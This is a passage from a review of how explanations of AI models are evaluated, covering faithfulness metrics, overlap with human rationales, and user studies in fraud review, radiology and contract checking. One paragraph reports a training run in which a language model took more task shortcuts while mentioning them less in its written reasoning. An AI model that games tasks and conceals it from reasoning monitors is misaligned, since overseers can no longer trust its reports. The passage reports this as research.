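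In the Shapley example, the model gives the payment a score of 580 with both the mismatched address and the unfamiliar device, 400 with the address alone, 360 with the device alone and 300 with neither. Here we add a third feature, the hour of purchase, which has no effect on the score. Three explanations might rank the features as follows.

| Order of importance | Output after one, two and three deletions | Share of the effect left | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
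|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address, device, hour | 360, 300, 300 | 0.21, 0, 0 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Device, address, hour | 400, 300, 300 | 0.36, 0, 0 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Hour, device, address | 580, 400, 300 | 1, 0.36, 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The Shapley values for this payment are 160 for the address, 120 for the device and zero for the hour. They give the first order, which does best on both scores. The explanation that puts the irrelevant hour first does worst. But both scores depend only on the order, so an explanation that gave the address 279 and the device 1 would score the same as the correct one.

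A second group of scores measures stability. If two payments are almost identical and the model treats them almost identically, their explanations should also be close. Write φ(*x*) for the list of attributions and ε for a small change to the case. Then

Sensitivity = ‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖<sub>2</sub> / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ ),

where the top line is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a trivial change raises the payment's score from 580 to 581. If the attributions move from 160 and 120 to 158 and 123, the sensitivity is about 3.6. If they jump to 100 and 181, it is about 86, and an analyst who saw both payments would have good reason to wonder which explanation to believe. Low sensitivity alone proves little, because a method that gave every payment the same numbers would score a perfect zero.

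Sparsity measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features:

Sparsity = ‖φ‖<sub>1</sub> / ‖φ‖<sub>2</sub>.

The numerator adds up the sizes of the attributions, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. For 160, 120 and 0, the ratio is 280/200, or 1.4. It would be 1 if a single feature had all the weight and about 1.73 if three features shared it equally, so a lower number means a sparser explanation, whether or not the explanation is true. Researchers value sparsity because they expect people to understand short explanations more easily. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detection, states that concentrated heat maps are clearer and easier for users to understand.

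### Inputs the model never saw

Most models require a value in every field, so researchers have to replace a feature's value instead of removing it. The replacement can produce a case that could not exist. Suppose a payment record has one field for whether the billing and shipping addresses differ and another for the distance between them. If a researcher changes the first to "no" and leaves the second at 900 kilometres, the record contradicts itself and is unlike anything in the training data. A sharp fall in the model's score might then be due to the contradiction and have little to do with how much the address mattered in the real payment.

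One remedy, ROAR, retrains the model after each round of removals so that the altered cases are no longer unlike its training data. But the scores then come from a series of new models rather than the one the analyst is using. The choice of substitute value also favours some methods over others. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a method will do better in a deletion test that fills gaps with the same value the method uses in its own calculations.

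Scores that are all supposed to measure faithfulness often disagree. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how several of them ranked explanation methods for models that read documents. One score correlated moderately with most of the others (around 0.5 to 0.65), while two did not correlate with any of the rest. Few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as a good explanation, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review.

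A weak metric can even give a misleading explanation a perfect score. Lakkaraju and Bastani measured fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation's rules give the same output as the model. They proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead, because it can conceal features the model uses and cite correlated ones instead. A deletion test on the classifier would have a better chance of exposing the bail explanation. If changing a defendant's recorded race changes the decision, the classifier uses race, which the explanation never mentions.

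These faults weaken particular scores, but the argument for checking faithfulness still holds, because asking users would not reveal the hidden feature either. A merchant choosing a panel for its analysts also needs to know whether the explanation with the better score will be more useful.

### Do better scores go with more useful explanations?

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gave an early warning about two inexpensive kinds of test, proxy tasks and ratings. The study used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged their fat content correctly three times in four. The AI explained its decisions either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people guessed what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, some without the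 AI, some with its advice alone and some with advice and explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Correct guesses in the proxy task | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred in the real task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct in the real task when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct in the real task when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

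People's preferences reversed between the two tasks, and in the real task most people preferred the explanation that left them more likely to follow wrong advice. The proxy task did not reveal this difference between the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that guessing the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, whereas they can skip it when making their own decision. When 11 people were asked to think aloud during the real task, which also forces attention, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task.

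The proxy task showed no difference in accuracy between the explanations, and there was no significant difference across all the meals in the real task either. The experiment used online workers and a simulated AI, and it did not test any automatic metric. But it did show that a proxy measure can miss the outcome that matters most, which is whether people catch the AI's mistakes.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested the link between faithfulness and understanding more directly by varying faithfulness. They showed 200 people wavy lines, each containing a peak or a valley that determined how a simulated AI classified it. Random ups and downs of similar size hid the important stretch, so people needed a heat map to find it. The researchers shifted the heat map so that it covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the important stretch. After 20 practice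 rounds with feedback, each participant predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines.

People with fully correct maps were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5 percent with maps that were 85 percent correct, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. Accuracy fell to 54.4 percent when the maps were 70 percent correct and 52.5 percent when they were 55 percent correct, and no participant in those two groups scored above 75 percent. Large errors in an explanation therefore made predictions considerably less accurate, but once the explanation was poor, making it worse changed little. Even with fully correct maps, many people stayed near chance, and some who predicted well gave the wrong rule when the researchers asked them to describe it.

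This is good evidence that faithfulness can matter, but Baer and colleagues set the correctness themselves rather than estimating it with a metric. Their participants also had no other information to rely on. A fraud analyst has the raw record and years of practice, so she may notice a false explanation, or do just as well without a true one.

Colin and colleagues tested an automatic metric with 1,150 online participants and six methods of drawing saliency maps. Participants studied images with a model's answers and the maps, then predicted its answers for new images without maps. The researchers divided the accuracy of these participants by that of people who had never seen a map, so a score of 1 means the maps made no difference. The six methods scored between 1.06 and 1.34 on a task where the model told huskies from wolves partly by the background, and between 1.05 and 1.13 on leaves from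 two plant families. On two species of fox, they scored between 0.90 and 1.00, so none helped.

Scores based on deletion did not predict which methods helped, and if anything, the methods with better scores were slightly less useful. One method was among the least useful for the huskies and wolves but tied for the most useful on the leaves, so no single ranking could have been right for both tasks. The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes predicted usefulness better. A map can correctly show that the model uses a fox's ears without showing what about the ears separates one species from the other. The study compared only 18 results, from six methods on three tasks, and its participants were lay people predicting a model's output, but it does show that a faithful explanation can be useless.

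Weaker evidence from ratings points the same way. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations that show how a case would have to change for the model to change its output. It compared seven metrics, including the number of features changed, with ratings from 167 people. The correlations were mostly weak and varied between datasets, and combining the metrics did not reliably help. With at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. It also relied on people's opinions of the explanations, and in the experiment with the meals, people preferred the explanation that was worse at exposing mistakes.

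### Eight versions of one explanation

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) was a larger test that included professional fraud analysts and measured their decisions. It compared eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in what they substitute for the features not yet revealed. The researchers trained neural networks to produce all eight quickly and in the same way, so that differences in computing shortcuts would not be mistaken for differences between the variants.

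The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, although many of the others knew machine learning well. The cases came from a real set of card payments and from four public datasets on maternal health, credit, income and home loans. Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short written reasons based on them, and they could look up the raw data. Every variant used the same layout. In a no-explanation control, participants saw only the model's advice. For each case, they chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

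The table gives each variant's average deletion score, along with its effects on people as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same as with no explanation. For clarity, a ratio of 1 means the same as the average for all the explanations.

| Variant | What replaces an absent feature | Deletion (lower is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
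| Zero baseline | Zero | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | A random value from the whole range | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | Values that occur together in another case | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately from different cases | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
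| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a different output | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy. If participants had been right in 70 percent of cases without an explanation, the lowest ratio, 0.76, would mean they were right in about 64 percent with one, and the highest, 1.19, about 74 percent. The margins of error are wide. On the same assumption, the true figure for the joint-marginal variant could be anywhere from about 66 to 80 percent, so the audit does not rule out a benefit that a merchant would care about. Explanations did not save time on the slowest decisions, and the zero baseline lengthened the typical decision by about 16 percent.

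Confidence did rise, evidently even with explanations that often put the wrong feature first. For the mean, conditional and counterfactual variants the odds ratios were between 1.49 and 1.58, so if half of the participants' ratings were "strong" without an explanation, about 60 percent would be with one. The neural networks reproduced two of these variants less accurately than any of the others. The network for the conditional variant picked the same most important feature as a much slower, more exact calculation in only 63 percent of cases, and the one for the counterfactual variant in 53 percent. For the other six variants the figure was at least 80 percent.

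Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The risk is real, but this result alone does not establish overreliance, because people can feel surer of decisions they would have made anyway. Establishing overreliance would require comparing how often people followed wrong advice when they saw an explanation and when they did not.

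The researchers then tested whether each explanation's metric scores predicted participants' clarity and confidence ratings for that case, controlling for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. None of the standard metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Sparsity was associated with lower confidence, contrary to the expectation that concentrated explanations are easier to use. The averages in the table are consistent with these results. The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the worst clarity rating. The filtered conditional variant was the sparsest and had the best insertion score, but participants found it confusing.

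### What the metrics had to predict

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that metrics cannot replace tests with users. Their results support this less strongly than they seem to, because they compared the metrics with ratings of clarity and confidence but not with accuracy. Neither rating is a good stand-in for usefulness. In this study, confidence rose while decisions got no better, so a merchant who chose variants using a metric that predicted confidence would have leaned towards the ones the researchers warn against.

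Comparing the metrics with accuracy would not have settled much either. None of the eight variants differed reliably from no explanation, so even a perfect measure of faithfulness would have had no detectable differences to predict. The results of Colin and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their methods did differ in usefulness and deletion scores still did not predict which were better. But their participants were lay people learning to predict an image model's output. It is still unknown whether any metric predicts how much an explanation improves professionals' decisions.

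The fixed screen limits the test of sparsity in another way, because participants saw four bars whether the full explanation was concentrated on two features or spread over fifty. A sparser explanation changed the bars' relative lengths but not their number. We can therefore learn little from the finding about whether an analyst would do better with three features on her screen than with ten. Deletion scores have a similar problem, since they depend on the order of all the features, most of which the participants never saw.

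All eight variants were also serious attempts at a faithful explanation. Their average deletion scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.20, and no arm of the audit included random or deliberately false attributions. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, large errors did clear damage, but the drop from 100 to 85 percent correct was too small to give a definite result. A metric might likewise detect a badly wrong explanation well but rank several reasonable ones poorly.

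Oliveira e Silva and colleagues similarly advise using these scores as debugging tools. A merchant could check whether the attributions change when it scrambles the model, whether they identify a feature it has planted, and whether removing the top-ranked features changes the model's score. A method that fails these checks should not be shown to analysts, even if they like it. Among the methods that pass, a deletion score of 0.11 instead of 0.16 is no reason to expect better decisions.

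## Comparing explanations with reasons written by people

Deletion scores and most other automatic metrics compare an explanation with the model, but many researchers compare it with a person's reasons. They have people label a set of cases and mark what justifies each label, such as the words that show a reviewer disliked a film, or the part of an X-ray that shows fluid around a lung. These marks are the human-written rationale, and an explanation scores well if it highlights roughly the same things. The marking is slow, but people do it only once, and researchers can then use the marks to score any number of models and methods.

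### Scoring the overlap

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this practice into a standard benchmark for language models. It brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for their answers, including film reviews, claims to check against source texts and reports of medical trials, and proposed a common set of scores.

Suppose a reader marks a ten-word passage of a film review as her reason for calling it negative. The explanation of a model's output highlights an eight-word passage that shares six words with hers.

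| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the highlighted words that she marked | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of her marked words that the explanation highlights | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | Shared words as a share of all words in either passage | 6/(10 + 8 − 6) | 0.50 |

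ERASER counts a passage as a match only if its intersection over union is above 0.5, so this explanation narrowly fails. With seven shared words, the figure would be 0.64 and the passage would count as a full match. For methods that give every word a weight instead of picking out a passage, DeYoung and colleagues rank the words by weight and measure precision and recall at every possible cut-off.

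Professionals can check an explanation against reasons written by people. A radiologist cannot tell what a network computed, but she knows where a collapsed lung shows on an X-ray. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) notes that heat maps help to show whether a model is using the region an expert would examine or something clinically irrelevant. A model that recognises a disease by a mark from one hospital's scanner will fail at hospitals whose scanners don't leave that mark. A researcher who checks thousands of images for overlap between the heat maps and the regions experts marked may notice the fault before it harms a patient.

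Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, add that an attribution is only as understandable as the features it refers to. They worked with experts in medicine, psychology and cosmology to define which groups of pixels, words or measurements an expert would recognise as a unit. For images from gallbladder operations, for example, they score each group of pixels a method produces by its best intersection over union with the organs experts outlined. Popular methods matched the experts' groupings poorly. Jin and colleagues call their benchmark application-grounded, but no surgeon uses the groupings to decide anything. A surgeon probably needs to recognise what an explanation refers to before she can use it, but recognising it may not improve her decision.

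### Overlap and faithfulness

Overlap with a human-written rationale measures plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap does not show that the model relied on the words people marked, so ERASER includes separate scores, based on deleting words, to measure that reliance.

When explanations are scored by how well they match human reasons, a faithful explanation can score worse than an unfaithful one. Suppose the merchant's fraud model relies heavily on an old browser version because one gang in the training data used it. Analysts who mark their own reasons for rejecting a payment choose the mismatched address and the unfamiliar device. An attribution that correctly lists only the browser version scores zero because it shares nothing with their marks. An explanation that lists whatever analysts usually mention gets a perfect score but hides the model's reliance on the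 browser version.

A low score may therefore mean that the model is using odd cues or that the explanation misdescribes a sensible model. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to tell which of these caused a badly placed heat map. Overlap can reveal a faulty model only if there is separate evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Figures in *Why do you think that?* (2020) show that overlap with human-written rationales can have little to do with a model's answers. Some are for an approach that Lei and colleagues published in 2016, in which one model picks words out of a document and another answers from those words. The table compares versions of this system with and without training on human-written rationales. Both scores are out of 100, and overlap is an F1 score based on ERASER's matching rule.

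| Dataset | Answers, without | Answers, with | Overlap, without | Overlap, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 71.8 | 71.9 | 0.0 | 21.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 27.1 |
| Film reviews | 92.0 | 91.4 | 1.2 | 12.4 |

On film reviews, the system scored 92.0 for its answers even though the passages it picked rarely matched the ones people had marked. Training it on people's marks raised the overlap on all three datasets and left the answers almost unchanged. A developer can therefore raise the overlap score by training a system on what people tend to mark.

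DeYoung and colleagues regard explanations of this type as faithful by construction, because the answering model receives only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that any such claim needs testing, because the model that selects the words could, for instance, predict the answer itself and encode it in its selection. They also describe systems in which a separate component learns from human examples to write explanations of a model's decisions. These explanations may be highly plausible, but they are not guaranteed to describe what the model did.

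Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human labels at all, and their objection is especially relevant to overreliance. When a model wrongly calls a favourable review negative, a faithful explanation should highlight the words that led to the error, but the human-written rationale marks the words that make the review favourable. The faithful explanation therefore scores badly against that rationale in the cases where a user most needs to see what went wrong.

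*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue, because a persuasive explanation serves the aims of whoever supplies it. Researchers may still be tempted to rely on overlap with human-written reasons, because tests of faithfulness give inconsistent results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes this inconsistency to the tests' different assumptions.

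Training can also make a language model's written reasoning look better while making it less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (getting credit for a task without really doing it) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

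Google's fuller safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. Neither experiment used Google's production models, and the first was small. Still, someone who relied on the reasoning to reveal shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start of the first run and more than one in three at the end. A developer who rewards a model for giving reasons people approve of creates a similar incentive, although Google was not trying to match human-written reasons.

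### When people mark different things

Overlap scoring treats one set of marks as the right answer, although people often disagree about what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues measured how well individual annotators agreed with the majority, and found an average F1 of 0.87 for checking claims, 0.80 for film reviews and 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about encyclopaedia articles. The explanation in the worked example scored 0.67 against its reference, slightly higher than the average annotator scored against the majority on the yes-or-no questions. These averages may overstate agreement, because on some datasets each annotator's own marks helped to form the majority.

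The dataset closest to professional work has no figure for agreement between annotators. DeYoung and colleagues had doctors mark the evidence in reports of medical trials. They expected the doctors to agree because of their expertise, but did not have several doctors mark the same reports.

Some of the disagreement arises because a reader justifying a label can stop once she has marked enough text to support it. If a review contains three damning sentences and she marks only one to support the label "negative", an explanation that highlights another gets no credit. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the evidence in part of the test data.

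The instructions given to annotators also affect how explanations score. One ERASER dataset contains pairs of sentences, and people had to say whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. When they answered "neither", the instructions let them mark words only in the second sentence. An explanation that highlighted a word in the first sentence therefore lost precision, even if the model had relied on that word.

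### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

For medical images, the human rationale is usually an outline drawn on the image. Saporta and colleagues had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, including fluid, lung lesions and medical devices. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, and the researchers used their agreement with the first pair as a benchmark for seven saliency methods. They scored the saliency maps by intersection over union and by hit rate, which is how often a map's highest-valued point fell inside the outline.

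An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. On one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the intersection over union was only 0.078, but the hottest point was inside the outline, so it counted as a hit. Hits are also more likely when the outlined area is large, so *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) reports both measures.

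Grad-CAM, which shows the image regions that contributed most to the score for a given finding, was the best method overall. On average, it did 26.6 percent worse than the benchmark radiologists on intersection over union and 29.4 percent worse on hit rate. It did worst on lung lesions, where its intersection over union was 76.2 percent lower than theirs. Performance tended to be worse for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

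The radiologists' agreement is not a firm ceiling on performance, although *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which uses the same outlines to test language models that can read images, describes it as one. For consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, Grad-CAM's intersection over union was 56.1 percent higher than the radiologists'. If radiologists disagree about where a hazy area ends, a rough patch may match one radiologist's outline better than another's careful outline does.

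The results for medical devices show that a low score for a map can be hard to interpret. The model scored 0.969 at telling whether an X-ray contained a device, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the hottest point of its map was on the device only 35.7 percent of the time. The model may have recognised devices from something else in the picture, or Grad-CAM may have misplaced thin objects such as tubes.

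An outline also records only part of a radiologist's reasons. Saporta and colleagues told the radiologists which findings were present and asked where each one was. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) notes that in ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection, a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes after seeing the name of the finding. A radiologist making a diagnosis might compare the two lungs or consider the patient's age, and neither would appear in the box.

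Saporta and colleagues' main results cover only findings that the model detected correctly. A doctor also needs to know whether a strange-looking map is a sign that the advice is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria investigated this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), using two image models that each made 303,768 decisions. They trained the models on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on other X-rays from that hospital and on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the models flagged were false alarms.

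On the findings that radiologists had also located, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for one model and 0.381 for the other, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. A doctor with a new patient has no outline to compare the map with, so Chapagai and colleagues used a looser check that a computer can apply to any X-ray. They divided the share of the map's heat that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the picture. If the chest fills half the picture and contains 80 percent of the heat, the ratio is 1.6.

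They then tested how well this ratio separated correct flags from false alarms, and compared it with the model's confidence. The table gives the results for the model with the better hit rate. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
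| Concentration of the map on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Model's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of this model's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3 percent. At the training hospital, selecting flags by their maps slightly raised the share of false alarms, from 63.6 to 64.8 percent. Because of this reversal, an error detector that the researchers had tuned at the training hospital did worse in Hanoi when it used the maps. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that the reversal arose largely because the model flagged a different mix of findings at each hospital, since within single findings the maps were close to uninformative at both.

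Their explanation for the weak results is that a confident false alarm usually rests on strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. But the check is much cruder than an outline, because a map that pointed to the wrong lung would easily pass. The study also had no doctors read the maps, so it cannot show what a radiologist would have noticed in them.

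### A colleague's explanation as a comparison

Human reasons are more useful in the experiment that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended, which compares a model's explanation with one written by a colleague. Participants in one arm see the model's explanation, and those in another see the colleague's. The researchers compare the decisions people make in each arm, so the two explanations don't have to be similar.

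Suppose fraud analysts decide 70 percent of payments correctly with the score alone and 71 percent when a SHAP panel is added. This result cannot show whether the panel is poor or no explanation would have helped. If a note from a senior colleague raises the figure to 80 percent, a better panel might be worth building. If the note leaves it at 71 percent, the merchant would probably gain more from improving the score or giving analysts more time. The calculation by Guo and colleagues puts an upper limit on what any explanation could add, and a colleague's note gives some idea of how much of that is achievable in practice. The panel might also help as much as the note while listing different features, so a merchant who screened panels by their overlap with the note would reject a useful one.

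A study arm that shows reasons written by a colleague needs careful design, because a colleague who has examined the payment gives a second opinion as well as a reason. Adding an arm that shows only her verdict would separate the effects of the two. The researcher must also decide what the colleague should write when the model is wrong. If she is told to justify the model's advice, she will write a persuasive case for a mistake, but letting her disagree will reveal the answer. Researchers have tried a related approach, giving dermatologists explanations modelled on specialists' own reasons.

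### Finding a task where explanations could matter

Many datasets with human-written rationales are unsuitable for this kind of experiment. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 datasets that researchers use to develop explanations for language models. They considered a dataset suitable for studying reliance only if somebody would want a model's output for the task, the inputs were realistic, and people found the task effortful or did it badly.

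One popular dataset asks what a waiter will do at the end of a meal, which people can answer without a model. ERASER uses questions from the same collection. Another dataset has the model judge a health claim using a professional fact-check of that claim, but a new claim would not have a fact-check yet. A third consists of laptop reviews that average 15 words, so a reader can tell whether a review is favourable without help. Of the 53 datasets, 30 had a real use and realistic inputs, 25 were demanding enough, and 17 met both conditions.

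Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues prioritized tasks where errors could do more than trivial harm. Only six of the 17 qualified, and two of those had problems with their data. The four they recommended cover medical trials, scientific claims, contracts and Indian legal documents. The medical trials dataset is a later, harder version of one in ERASER, and they recommended none of the other six ERASER datasets.

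A task's suitability also depends on how good the model is. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained a model that had an average F1 of only 48.5 out of 100 on the medical trials, too low for working with it to make sense. On the contracts, their model beat the previous published result by 24.5 points, which made that task worth studying. A task is also unsuitable if the model is almost always right, because people would have little to add. Models have improved so much since 2024 that this may now be the case for some of the four tasks, and the researchers advise checking again before each study.

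### Checking contracts with a model

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues ran their own study with the contracts. The participants had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal jobs. They read non-disclosure agreements and judged whether each agreement supported a given statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. Each condition had 35 to 40 people, who each read up to six agreements and had seven minutes to judge each statement.

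The researchers took several steps to stop participants from copying the model. In the conditions without explanations, participants could choose to see the model's answer, but only after a delay. Later conditions gave them a fictional job and past record, a "don't know" option and feedback after each decision. Two conditions added explanations, which participants saw only after giving a first answer. One explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, and the other showed the three most influential training examples.

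| Condition | F1 points below the model alone | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and the model's confidence | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| Also a role, a record and "don't know" | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Also feedback | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Also highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Training examples instead of highlights | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% |

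In every condition, participants scored at least 9.5 F1 points below the model working alone. The fairest comparison for the explanations is the condition with feedback, which was otherwise nearly the same. Highlights narrowed the gap with the model by about one point. Participants agreed with the model's right answers slightly more often, but when the model was wrong, they were correct only 14.8 percent of the time, down from 26.9 percent.

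That drop may not be reliable. Each condition had about 220 decisions, and the model was wrong on roughly one statement in nine, so each of these percentages probably rests on about 25 cases. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues conclude only that highlights did not consistently reduce overreliance or underreliance and may sometimes have increased them. The study did not test explanations written by a colleague, so it cannot show whether a better explanation would have helped. Only five people tried the task without the model, on two statements each, which is too few to show whether the model's advice helped.

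The researchers also tested whether the highlights would help other language models predict which answers were wrong. With highlights, the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o identified fell from 17.5 to 15 percent, and the share that a smaller model identified fell from 10 to 5 percent. The explanations for the chest X-rays also didn't help a computer find errors.

In a follow-up, 43 participants judged only statements that the model had got wrong according to the dataset, and the researchers warned them that the AI had probably made a mistake. The participants' F1 was 34.2 percent. Many said that the highlights had helped them find the relevant part of the agreement, even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Such highlights would score well if measured by their overlap with a lawyer's marks, even though the advice they accompany is wrong.

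Five participants objected that the official answer was wrong. One of the researchers then rechecked 29 of these hard cases and changed the label in 11 of them. With the new labels, the participants' F1 on the 29 cases rose from 34.9 to 79.4 percent, and the model's rose from 0 to 27.3 percent. The participants' gain is partly due to the method. The researcher changed a label only where a participant had disagreed with it and the researcher's own reasoning matched the participant's, so every change favoured the participants.

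Even if some of those 11 changes were mistaken, the recheck shows that wrong labels are a serious problem for studies of reliance. Researchers can measure overreliance only on cases where the model is wrong, and when a model is usually right, a large share of its apparent errors may be errors in the labels. A participant who correctly agrees with the model on such a case is counted as overrelying on it. Wrong labels also make overlap scores less reliable, because a rationale written to justify a wrong label is a poor standard for judging an explanation. Researchers could reduce the problem by having a second expert, who hasn't seen the participants' answers, recheck every case where the model and the label disagree.

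## Fraud analysts: why two studies of one task disagree

Researchers could check analysts' decisions against the recorded outcomes of the online merchant's archived payments, without asking another expert. The same three professional analysts reviewed such payments in two experiments, with the same fraud model and the same three explanation methods. In the earlier experiment, published by Jesus and colleagues in 2021, the fraud score seemed to make the analysts worse, and explanations seemed to partly reverse this. In the later one, which Amarasinghe and colleagues released in 2022 and published in 2024, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, while explanations only slowed them down.

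Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the reversal to seemingly small choices in the earlier study's design. The published figures suggest a narrower disagreement, mostly about the score and hardly at all about explanations.

### An even mix of fraud and honest payments

Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 payments from November 2019 so that half were fraudulent. All had scores in the range that goes to human review. The analysts could only approve or reject each payment. They reviewed 200 payments with the transaction data alone, then 200 with the score added, and finally 300 with each kind of explanation.

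| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments rejected | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score, analysts spent 15 seconds less on each payment, but their accuracy fell by 11 points. Both differences were significant at the 10 percent level, the threshold in both experiments. With explanations, accuracy rose again to between 56.5 and 59.7 percent, and the paper's abstract says that all three methods improved on the score alone. But the paper's tests found no significant difference in accuracy between any explanation and the score alone. The researchers had chosen 300 payments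 per method to detect a difference of 15 points, and the largest gain they saw was 8.7. Amarasinghe and colleagues, in the version published in 2024, nevertheless credit this earlier experiment with a statistically significant gain from explanations.

The stage with the score alone looks odd in other ways. The analysts rejected 25 percent of the frauds and nearly 20 percent of the honest payments, so they could barely tell the two apart. About an eighth of the payments went to all three analysts, so their decisions could be compared. Pairs of analysts agreed on 77 percent of these payments with the data alone but 63 percent with the score, which is no better than chance given how often they approved. This comparison used about 25 payments per stage, a set that Jesus and colleagues call too small.

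The share of frauds also differed between stages. The published rates fit 92 frauds among 200 payments in the stage with data only, and 104 among 196 in the stage with the score. Since the analysts approved at least three-quarters of payments throughout, extra frauds lowered their accuracy. Averaging the share of frauds caught and the share of honest payments approved removes this effect, because it gives the accuracy they would have had if half the payments were frauds. That figure is 60.1 percent with data only and 52.7 percent with the score, so the apparent harm from the score shrinks from 11 points to about 7.

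### The true fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real share of fraud among reviewed payments, 15 percent, and gave the analysts 500 payments per arm that they had not seen before. The analysts could now escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague would take ten minutes and always decide correctly, so an escalated fraud counts as caught.

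| Arm | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments rejected | Escalated | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
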